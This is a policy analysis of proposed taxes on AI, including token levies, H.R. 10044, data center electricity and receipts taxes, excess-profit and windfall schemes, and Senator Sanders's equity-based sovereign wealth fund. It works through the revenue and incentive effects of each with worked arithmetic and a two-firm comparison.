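A specific levy is a fixed sum per physical unit, and an ad valorem levy is a percentage of the price. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10. A specific levy of $0.20 per million tokens and an ad valorem levy of 2% raise the same amount at first. The table shows what happens if the price falls 13-fold each year.

| | Price of a million tokens | Specific levy | Specific levy as a share of the price | Ad valorem levy of 2% |
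|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10.00 | $0.20 | 2% | $0.20 |
| After one year | $0.77 | $0.20 | 26% | $0.015 |
| After two years | $0.06 | $0.20 | 338% | $0.001 |

A specific levy that was hardly noticeable would become a heavy tax within a year without a vote in the legislature. The ad valorem levy would stay at 2%, but the developer would have to sell 13 times as many tokens each year for it to raise the same amount.

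The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. It measures the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, rather than in the price of a token. The cost of a score can fall because tokens get cheaper, because a model needs fewer of them, or because a small new model matches a large old one. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

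Many customers also use the savings to buy better models or give them longer tasks. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that a percentage levy on its sales would have raised far more money even as AI got cheaper. The table is therefore a stress test for a levy and probably too pessimistic as a forecast of token prices.

A specific levy would also push customers toward expensive models, even if prices didn't fall. A charge of $0.20 per million tokens adds 2% to the price of an advanced model at $10, but doubles the price of a simple model at $0.20. Another problem is that developers define their own tokens. Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. A developer that fitted twice as much text into each token would halve its levy while doing the same work.

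While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed that large AI companies pay "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Tax, but he gave no figure. The fraction would have to be tiny, because at $10 per million tokens, one token costs a thousandth of a cent, and a levy of a tenth of a cent per token would be 100 times that price.

### H.R. 10044: the higher of two charges

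The most developed token tax in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 6 August 2026 with two colleagues. The tax would pay for a program that creates jobs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, explains that companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models would pay the higher of two amounts each year:

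token test: token rate × fair market value of the tokens processed

revenue test: transaction rate × (payments for AI services + certain deals with related companies)

When unemployment is 5% or less, the token rate is 2% and the transaction rate is 3%. Both rates are percentages of value, so a fall in token prices would not make the tax much heavier. In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar said the double test would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token.

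At these rates, a company owes more under the token test than under the revenue test only if its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. A developer that sells $100 million of tokens at the market price would owe $2 million under the token test and $3 million under the revenue test, so it would pay $3 million. A company with the same AI revenue that processes $400 million worth of tokens, most of them in its own free search engine, would pay $8 million under the token test.

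Depending on its wording, the token test could therefore cover Google's use of its models in its own products, which a levy on sales would miss. PRIA refers to tokens a company processes, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens a company sells. If only sold tokens counted, the search company would owe $3 million. Officials would also have to put a market value on tokens that nobody bought, and an unreleased model has no outside price to guide them.

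The rates rise with U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. This could suit a fund for displaced workers, since the rates would be higher when more people needed help. But U-4 rises in any recession. After a banking crisis, AI companies would owe a higher rate because of job losses they did not cause, possibly just as their customers were cutting back. And if AI held down wages without raising unemployment, the rates would stay low. PRIA notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies, which might help only in a severe recession.

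For open-weight models, the company that uses the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to Casar's office. An insurer that ran a downloaded model on its own servers and cut its claims staff would owe the tax. This rule is meant to close the largest gap in a token levy, but it would be hard to enforce. The insurer could argue that the staff had left for other reasons, or that the model only helped those who stayed. A new insurer that had never employed claims staff might owe nothing, because it had no workforce costs to reduce. Since nobody sells the tokens, the company's own logs may be the only record of how many it used.

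The 3% rate would raise up to $3.9 billion a year based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest annualized revenues, as much as Amodei's suggested levy would. Other developers would add to that total, but the bill's exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses would reduce it.

### Two taxes on data centers

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a simpler tax in the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centers with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The tax would apply to both grid electricity and power generated on site, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Techstrong IT calculates that a 100-megawatt data center running continuously would owe about $8.76 million a year, and a 1-gigawatt center about $87.6 million.

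Those are small sums compared with the value of the computing. Suppose an AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for $3 an hour. The tax would add 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.5%, to the rental price. At that power use, a company could run more than 600 chips before reaching the threshold.

Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of US data centers' use in 2023. Data centers have grown a great deal since then, so the tax would probably raise more. The bill divides the money equally among funds for conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways and energy loan guarantees, with none for AI safety or displaced workers.

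The bill places the tax "on each data center" without saying whether the owner, the operator or the tenant must pay, and it does not adjust the one-cent rate for inflation. A fixed levy per unit is much less dangerous on electricity than on tokens, because electricity prices don't fall 13-fold. But each generation of chips does more work per kilowatt-hour, so the levy would shrink relative to the amount of AI it covered. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

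On 23 October 2026, Senator Wyden released draft legislation to tax data centers' receipts (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) had outlined the tax's main features in August. Companies that operate data centers in the United States would pay a low single-digit percentage of those centers' receipts.

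A company that uses a data center only for its own AI service has no such earnings to report. The white paper's answer is a minimum figure based on costs: part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, plus yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. The company would pay on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion to build and $500 million a year to run. If the rules counted a fifth of the building cost each year and added a 10% margin, the minimum would be

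($2 billion + $0.5 billion) × 1.1 = $2.75 billion

A 2% tax on that would raise $55 million a year, even if the company sold no computing to anyone else. Integrated companies such as Google would therefore lose much of the advantage that an ordinary tax on sales gives them.

The white paper suggests applying the minimum to any company whose data center assets cost more than $25 billion. It would also apply to any data center that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic would very probably count as such a customer, because its compute bill for the first half of 2026 alone was more than four times that threshold.

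Other rules narrow the tax. For all but the largest companies, it would exclude the share of a data center's assets dating from before 2024. If $1 million of the equipment dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would fall by 20%. The proposal also exempts a company's own small IT department if the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. An insurer that ran an open-weight model in such a department would pay nothing.

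The white paper would tax data centers in space but does not settle how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. A developer might therefore avoid the tax by using a data center in Canada. The paper suggests that America's lead in advanced data centers and barriers other than tax may limit the movement abroad. That might be true at a 1% rate, but less so at a rate high enough to support many displaced workers.

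The white paper gives no estimate of the revenue. It says the largest data center companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. If all of that were in the United States and the minimum rule counted a fifth of it as receipts each year, every percentage point of tax would raise about $1.4 billion a year from that construction alone. Running costs and the profit margin would add more, and any part built abroad would reduce it. (These companies may also have to contribute to the Universal Service Fund.)

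Wyden's package would also remove several tax breaks for data centers, including the deduction of the full cost of new equipment in the year of purchase. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and pays tax at 21% saves $210 million in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. At 8% interest, the delay would cost it about $29 million, equivalent to a 2.9% levy on the chips. A company with no taxable profit would lose nothing immediately.

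Supporters see this as ending a subsidy. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, which wants all businesses to recover their investment costs on the same terms, said the change might drive data centers overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also fears that blocking data centers would send them abroad, but he would start by removing their subsidies and predicts that companies would build them anyway. If he is right, ending subsidies specific to data centers would raise money with little harm. Slower deductions for data centers alone are harder to justify on grounds of neutrality, because other businesses would keep the faster ones.

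### Why economists object to taxing inputs

Chips, electricity and most tokens are inputs, meaning things that businesses buy to make something else. The main argument against taxing them comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed in 1971 that if a government can tax everything households buy, at whatever rates it likes, it should not tax the inputs businesses buy from one another. The result also assumes that competition leaves no excess profits, or that the government can tax those profits.

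Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of AI or $110 of staff time. A 20% levy raises the price of the AI to $120, so the insurer uses staff. The work now costs $10 more, and the levy brings in no revenue. The government could instead have raised $20 by taxing the insurance policies, and the insurer would have kept using AI.

The loss depends on what the staff would otherwise do. If they would have found equally productive jobs, the economy loses the full $10. If they would otherwise be unemployed, hiring them costs society less than their wages, and the levy may do no harm. Economists who expect AI to cause long-lasting unemployment therefore have more reason to accept a tax on inputs than those who expect workers to find new jobs quickly.

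The argument against taxing inputs also assumes that a government can use the ideal set of taxes on households instead. The United States can't easily do this, because it has no national tax on consumption and state sales taxes leave out many services. If training a powerful model puts other people at risk, a levy that reflects the risk can also make the economy more efficient. Korinek and Lockwood accept this general principle for harmful activities, but they leave the risks of AI out of their analysis. A levy per training operation would be a crude way to apply the principle, since a developer that tests its model carefully would pay as much as a reckless one with a model of the same size.

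Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax only final users' tokens, and not compute, holds only while people are the main consumers. If autonomous AI systems later consume much of what the economy produces, the government would need to tax AI capital directly, and a compute tax would be one way to do that.

They compare this later problem to managing a harvest. Taking too much of the AI capital now would slow its growth, but taking too little would leave people poorer today. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. A tax of 4% on $1,000 billion of AI capital would raise $40 billion a year. If that capital would otherwise grow by 10% a year, it would still grow by 6%.

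Growiec and colleagues use a different model but also conclude that governments will eventually need to tax capital. In their model, production needs physical equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, chips and robots become the scarce input, and their share of income rises toward 100%. Taxes on that capital could then pay for a basic income, or the government could spread ownership of it more widely. Neither model is a strong reason to tax compute today, when businesses still need human workers for most tasks.

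Exempting business use would reduce revenue, though. If businesses bought four fifths of a developer's tokens, a 3% levy on the other buyers would raise only 0.6% of the developer's sales. The exemption would also require a way to tell business use from personal use, since a freelance designer may use one subscription for both. A country with a value-added tax already has a system for this. H.R. 10044 generally taxes tokens whether a business or a household buys them.

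### The case for taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues agree with Korinek and Lockwood that a token tax should apply only to final use. They define it as a percentage of what the developer bills, and would exempt companies with revenue below a threshold. Their most persuasive argument is that the customer's country would collect the tax, even if it had no AI developers or large data centers of its own. Greece or Argentina, for example, could tax what its residents buy even though it can't tax computing in Texas.

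Irwin and colleagues also argue that the tax is enforceable, and propose that cloud companies check what developers report. A cloud company would first try to verify the number of tokens without seeing inside the model. If that failed, the developer would owe tax on the number typical for that kind of model, an approach they compare to Norway's "norm taxes". As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this last, most intrusive method would work today.

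Developers can mislead an auditor by representing the same text with fewer tokens, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or hiding some of the tokens a model uses while it reasons. But most of these tricks matter less for a percentage tax than the paper implies. If a customer pays $1,000, the tax authority can charge 10% of the invoice without counting tokens. It needs to count them only for a levy of a fixed amount per token, or for tokens that nobody pays for, such as those a company uses in its own products. The auditor might also have a conflict of interest, since Google would be auditing itself and Amazon owns part of Anthropic.

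Irwin and colleagues also compare levies on tokens and operations. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a levy on operations falls by half even though the customer gets the same work. They argue that a levy on tokens stays the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so the tax also falls if the developer passes the savings on to customers. They acknowledge that operations are easier to audit and would accept a combination of the two levies.

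They take seriously the risk that taxes will drive developers away, citing research that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. This is a better argument against taxes on data centers or profits than against a tax on sales to local customers. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% tax on the AI tokens it uses.

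### Slowing AI or raising money

Patel and Gordon expect a tax on AI to slow its use without raising enough money. They would prefer broader changes to how capital is taxed, since, according to Leddy, income from capital is already taxed less than income from work. ITIF's concern about investment applies more to levies on chips and data centers than to a levy on tokens for final users.

Some supporters want a token tax to slow automation. Casar's office says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage companies get from automating them. Osmonbekov quotes Bill Gates, who also wants to tax tokens and robots, as saying the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

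A low tax on tokens would save few jobs. Suppose an employer can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year with $6,000 of tokens. A 3% tax adds $180, which wouldn't change the employer's decision. The tax would have to be 900% for the tokens to cost as much as the worker. If the employer then kept the worker, it would buy no tokens and pay no tax.

The table shows the trade-off for AI sales of $100 billion, assuming that developers pass the whole tax on to customers and that customers buy about 1.5% less for each 1% rise in price.

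| Tax rate | Fall in AI use | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | $2.9bn |
| 50% | 46% | $27bn |
| 200% | 81% | $38bn |
| 900% | 97% | $28bn |

Nobody knows how customers would respond to such large price increases. Many would switch to open-weight models on their own machines well before the tax reached 200%, so revenue would peak at a lower tax rate.

A 3% tax has little effect on how much AI people use, so the aims of raising money and discouraging automation hardly conflict. The tax can help pay for retraining, but it can't do much to stop employers from replacing workers. Casar argues that by taxing AI, "we tax something that would grow as unemployment grows". That makes sense for a tax meant to raise money, as long as the rate stays low enough for AI use to keep growing. If the tax discouraged automation, fewer displaced workers would need support, but there would also be less money for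 those who did.

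## Charging profits or taking shares in the firms

A company owes a levy on profit only after it has covered its costs. Many economists prefer such a levy to one on sales or compute, because it avoids charging tax on prices that already include tax and spares sellers with thin margins. But the money arrives late. The leading AI developers have hardly any taxable profit, although investors value Anthropic alone at more than a trillion dollars. The government could avoid this delay by taking shares instead, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed that it take half of each large AI company's shares.

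### Why economists like taxing profit

Investors need a normal return, roughly what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Economists call anything above that a rent. Suppose investors need $8 a year for every $100 they put in, and a data center earns $30. A tax of half the $22 rent leaves them $19, so they still build it. But if the tax took half of all profit, a weaker project that earns $10 would leave them only $5, and they would put their money elsewhere.

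Korinek and Lockwood would leave the normal return on investment untaxed but heavily tax profits above it, known as rents, when they come from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, according to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly want governments to tax innovators' rents and share out the revenue so that AI makes some people richer without making others poorer, according to the companion summary *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*.

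The Cato Institute (2026) objects that taxes on capital lower wages, because companies invest less and workers have fewer good tools. This is a strong argument against taxing the normal return on capital, but a weaker one against taxing rents, the profits above that return, if officials can tell the two apart.

### Losses at the developers, low tax at the giants

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, even though revenue rose almost 50% (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

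Anthropic is closer to making a profit. Nolan reports that its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Because the charges turned that profit into a loss, an oversight fee capped by operating profit would have fallen to zero.

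Anthropic's value rose about eightfold in less than a year, from $183 billion at the time of a December 2025 cover story (Fortune, 2026) to $1.5 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share sale (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

AI developers will pay little corporate tax for some time after they stop making losses. US companies can carry old losses forward and set them against up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. A developer with at least $8 billion in old losses that earns $10 billion would owe 21% of only $2 billion, or $420 million. Rising share prices reduce the bill further. If a company promises an employee a share worth $10 and hands it over when it is worth $83, it can generally deduct $83. The employee pays income tax on the same $83, so the government loses less revenue than the company saves in tax.

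The large technology companies do make profits, but they pay little federal tax on them. The table uses 2025 figures from *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes.

| Company | US profit | Federal income tax rate | Tax paid | Tax saved through faster equipment deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4bn | 7.9% | $11.4bn | $3.3bn |
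| Microsoft | $100.9bn | 2.4% | $2.4bn | $12.0bn |
| Amazon | $89.0bn | 1.4% | $1.2bn | $6.5bn |
| Meta | $79.4bn | 3.6% | $2.9bn | $4.9bn |

The four companies paid about $18 billion in tax on $414 billion of profit. At the full 21% rate they would have paid $69 billion more, over three times the cost of supporting a million displaced workers for a year at $20,000 each. Faster deductions for equipment account for almost 40% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from tax breaks for research, employee shares and exports.

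### What immediate write-offs do

Companies can write off most equipment in full in its first year if it entered service after 19 January 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year before equipment costs. It buys $60 billion of equipment in the first year, $80 billion in the second and $100 billion in the third, then stops. The table shows its tax at 21%.

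| Period | Immediate write-off | Deduction spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | $12.6bn | $44.5bn |
| Years 4–7 | $84.0bn | $52.1bn |
| Total | $96.6bn | $96.6bn |

The company pays the same total tax either way, but with the write-off it pays most of the tax later. If it kept increasing its spending every year, it could keep postponing much of the tax.

Write-offs also turn the corporate tax into something close to a tax on rents, which are profits above the normal return. Suppose the normal return is 8%. A company that buys a $100 machine saves $21 of tax at once. If the machine returns $108 a year later, the company owes $22.68, which is the $21 plus 8% interest, so the project bears no tax overall. If the machine returns $150, the company owes $31.50. The extra $8.82 is 21% of the $42 above the normal return.

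This is the best argument for the rule. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson say in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis, that existing taxes on companies, investors and property will probably capture any unusually large profits from AI. Those taxes may capture less than the example suggests. A company that borrows to buy the machine also deducts the interest, so its normal return is subsidized, and a multinational may move the profit abroad before it is taxed.

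Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would use the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* to end write-offs for AI data centers, except those with high environmental ratings. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, including $26 billion in the first four years. From 2034 it would reduce revenue, because companies would still be claiming deductions that they would otherwise have used up by then. The analysts expect the bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

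That pattern would suit a fund that needs money quickly and can close after a few years, but not an agency that must pay salaries indefinitely.

Leddy reports that ITEP analysts Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, also want to tax some of the wealth AI creates for owners, either as it builds up or when heirs receive it. This would tax the rise in Anthropic's value, which a tax on the company's profit misses. It would also force some owners to sell shares or borrow to pay tax on gains they have not yet cashed in.

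### Taxing only the excess

A government can also charge a higher rate on profit above the normal return:

levy = rate × (profit − normal rate of return × capital invested)

Under a 40% levy on profit above a normal return of 8%, a developer that has invested $100 billion and made $30 billion in profit would owe 40% × ($30 billion − $8 billion) = $8.8 billion. If it made $8 billion or less, it would owe nothing. Senator Kelly's plan for a worker fund includes an excess-profits tax.

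A developer's capital is hard to measure because its main investments are research and training runs, many of them on rented chips. If the law counted only the buildings and chips that the developer owned, nearly all of its profit would look excessive.

In 2022 the European Union charged fossil fuel companies at least 33% of the part of their profits that was more than 20% above their recent average. This formula works for an established industry hit by a price shock, but an AI developer's recent average is a loss, so it would treat the developer's first ordinary profit as a windfall.

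A successful firm's profits also overstate the return on investing in the industry, because they leave out the firms that failed. Suppose ten developers each invest $10 billion. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $110 billion. As a group, investors have made 10%, barely above normal. But the survivor has made $100 billion on $10 billion of capital, so a 40% levy would take almost $40 billion and leave the group with a loss of about 30%. The government could refund part of the failed firms' costs, but it would then be paying out money in the years when it needed to raise some.

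### A promise made before the profits exist

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the windfall clause, under which an AI company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion). It would owe $400 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. Alphabet's US profit in 2025 was about an eighth of that threshold.

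A company risks little by making the promise now, because it thinks it unlikely to reach the threshold. The promise needs no new tax law, and a trust could spend the money in any country. But it would raise nothing for years, and probably nothing ever. Competitors that refused to sign would owe nothing. Someone would also have to enforce the promise against one of the richest organizations in history, which could keep its reported profit below the threshold by reinvesting.

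### A higher minimum tax worldwide

Governments have already agreed on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, other countries can collect another $1 billion. *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, a proposal from the nonprofit Windfall Trust, would gradually raise the minimum for the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%, which would let other countries collect $2 billion instead.

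A second part of the agreement would help countries where no AI company is based. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half its revenue, according to Windfall Trust. The agreement would let the countries where a company's customers live tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin. Suppose a developer makes $40 billion on sales of $100 billion. Its profit above the margin is $30 billion, and a quarter of that is $7.5 billion. A country with 2% of the sales could tax $150 million of profit, which would yield $37.5 million at a 25% rate. Windfall Trust proposes raising the share from a quarter to as much as half.

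Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide, compared with $155 billion to $190 billion at 15%. Those sums come from all large multinationals, and AI developers with losses would add nothing. Politics is a bigger obstacle. The rule on taxing profits in customers' countries has stalled over American objections, and the minimum tax is going ahead without applying to American multinationals, though a country can still top up the tax on profits they book there. Windfall Trust accepts that its plan is long-term. A country that acted alone would risk losing investment, which is why World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy* advises governments not to tax profits more heavily than other countries do.

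### Half the shares: Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or S. 4825, would not wait for profits. It applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from any of these activities:

- running AI data centers
- making chips and other hardware for them
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations
- researching or making advanced robots

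It would therefore cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government owned half. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, leaving its existing owners with half the company. No cash would leave the company, and nobody would have to value it to collect the tax. Supporters at the LPE Project add that shareholders would bear most of the cost and the public would pay nothing for its stake.

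Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund another share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to staff. That would make selling shares an expensive way to raise money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. Half of any value the data center adds goes to the fund, which contributes nothing, so the private owners break even only if the data center is worth $20 billion. If the company borrowed the money instead, they would break even at $10 billion. Companies would probably borrow more and give their staff fewer shares.

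A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Google would need to split its models, AI chips and data centers from its search engine, with no shared directors or joint ventures. Large companies usually take a year or more to complete much simpler splits. The bill would also bar companies in other lines of business from holding an AI company, so Amazon and Google might have to give up their stakes in Anthropic.

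Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. Existing companies would find it hard to leave. If a foreign company took over an American AI developer but the old owners kept more than half of it, the law would generally still treat it as American unless it did substantial business in its new home country. But the law could not stop founders from starting their next company abroad. In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

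### Turning shares into cash

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on health care, education, housing and the environment. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person, before running costs.

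The shares might not produce that much cash. Under the bill, the payments cannot force the fund to sell shares. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will pay no dividends. Large US companies together pay dividends of little more than 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person. To pay the rest, it could sell shares voluntarily, or use its votes to demand dividends from money the companies would otherwise spend on research and computing. The LPE Project suggests that the government could also borrow against the shares.

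The payments would be unsteady too. The bill itself cites Alaska's oil fund, whose annual dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. An AI fund would own shares in a single industry. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and were near $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A half stake would have lost about $180 billion in those few hours. (The $1.3 trillion reported for the close probably leaves out shares that staff and others have yet to receive.)

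The bill bases the payout on the fund's average month-end value over only one year. If the fund fell by half and stayed there, the payout would soon drop from $350 billion to $175 billion. With a five-year average, the payout would still be $315 billion in the first year after the fall, which would give Congress time to adjust. For companies that are not listed, such as OpenAI, officials would use the latest sale price or an appraisal, so an optimistic funding round could raise the promised payout without bringing in any cash.

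OpenAI has proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund". Sanders's bill quotes the proposal as promising every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". That growth could also occur in hospitals, banks and factories that use AI, and a fund that also owned shares in these businesses would be steadier than one that owned only AI companies.

The quoted promise leaves open who would pay for the shares, which matters a great deal. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4% to buy shares that returned 7%, the public would gain $3 billion a year after interest. If companies handed over the same shares for nothing, the public would gain $7 billion a year, at the expense of the existing owners. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Anthropic has also called for national wealth funds.

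### An owner that also regulates

An independent seven-member commission would manage Sanders's fund and appoint directors to the companies' boards. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The bill would protect the directors it appoints from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of profit.

The commission would have real voting power because the bill requires each company to hand over shares of every class. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. If the government received only ordinary shares in Anthropic, it would have about a quarter of the votes on those matters.

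Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that a government can fairly regulate firms it owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he wrote, in a passage that Leddy quotes. He also distinguishes the plan from the Norwegian and Alaskan funds, which grew out of resources those governments already owned or controlled.

To limit commissioners' conflicts of interest, the bill would bar them from owning shares in AI companies or working for one in the five years after they left, and would require them to publish their votes. The public's own financial interest in the companies is harder to deal with. If a safety regulator withdrew a dangerous model and the fund lost 10% of its value, everyone's annual payment would fall by about $100, and people would complain to politicians.

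The government already has a milder version of this conflict, because it collects up to 21% of companies' profits in tax. But voters don't receive that money as personal checks that shrink when regulation lowers profits.

Public ownership could also help with safety. Anthropic plans to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and a shareholder with half of every company could ask them all to slow down together. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct, so this would require an exception for safety.

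A far smaller transfer could pay for safety work without these problems. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, one percent of Anthropic is worth $13 billion. An endowment could sell those shares gradually, reinvest in a broad mix of assets and spend 4%, or $520 million, a year, which would be enough for several national evaluators. The market could probably absorb the sale, since Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion. Selling the shares would also keep the evaluators' income from depending on the company they tested.

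Other countries would get nothing from Sanders's fund, although their residents' spending on AI would help fill it. A country without an AI company can't take shares from one, but it can buy shares now that Anthropic trades publicly. A government that expected AI to reduce its wage tax revenue could hold such shares as a partial hedge. It would have to pay the market price, and it could lose much of what it invested if AI companies turned out to be worth less than investors think.

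## Testing the four bases on the same two firms

The levies described so far come from different countries and industries, so their records are hard to compare. The example in this section instead uses two invented firms and charges both on payroll, sales, compute and profit in turn. Firm A develops AI models. Firm B is a traditional employer, such as an insurer with a large claims department. Both operate in the same country, and at first neither buys anything from the other.

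| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10bn | $10bn |
| Payroll | $0.4bn | $3bn |
| Compute spending | $5bn | $0.1bn |
| Profit or loss | $1bn loss | $0.8bn profit |

Firm A spends half of its sales revenue on compute. Anthropic's ratio was about the same in the second quarter of 2026, when it had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Firm A's loss places it between the two leading developers. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 10% of revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

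### Who pays at the start

Suppose the government wants $17 million a year from the two firms. For each base, it finds the rate by dividing $17 million by the firms' combined total. Their payrolls add up to $3.4 billion, for example, so the payroll rate is 0.5%.

| Levy | Rate | Firm A pays | Firm B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 0.5% | $2.0m | $15.0m |
| Sales | 0.085% | $8.5m | $8.5m |
| Compute spending | 0.333% | $16.7m | $0.3m |
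| Profit | 2.125% | nothing | $17.0m |

A pays almost the whole sum under the compute levy and nothing under the profit levy. Under the payroll levy, its bill depends on the share of revenue it spends on staff. If that share were 19%, as Anthropic's was in the first half of 2026, A would owe $9.5 million at the same rate.

### Case one: B replaces staff with A's AI

B buys AI from A and cuts its payroll by 40%, from $3 billion to $1.8 billion. It pays half of the $1.2 billion saving to A and keeps the rest. A spends half of its new income on compute. The rates stay the same.

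The payroll levy now raises $11.0 million, because wages have fallen by $1.2 billion. The sales levy raises $17.5 million, because A's sales rise by $600 million while B sells as much insurance as before. The compute levy raises $18.0 million, because A buys another $300 million of computing.

The profit levy does best, at $29.8 million. The extra money comes from B, whose profit rises from $800 million to $1.4 billion. A's loss shrinks from $1 billion to $700 million, but it still pays nothing because it has no profit to tax. A would need about four customers like B to make a profit, and even then the law might let it subtract its old losses.

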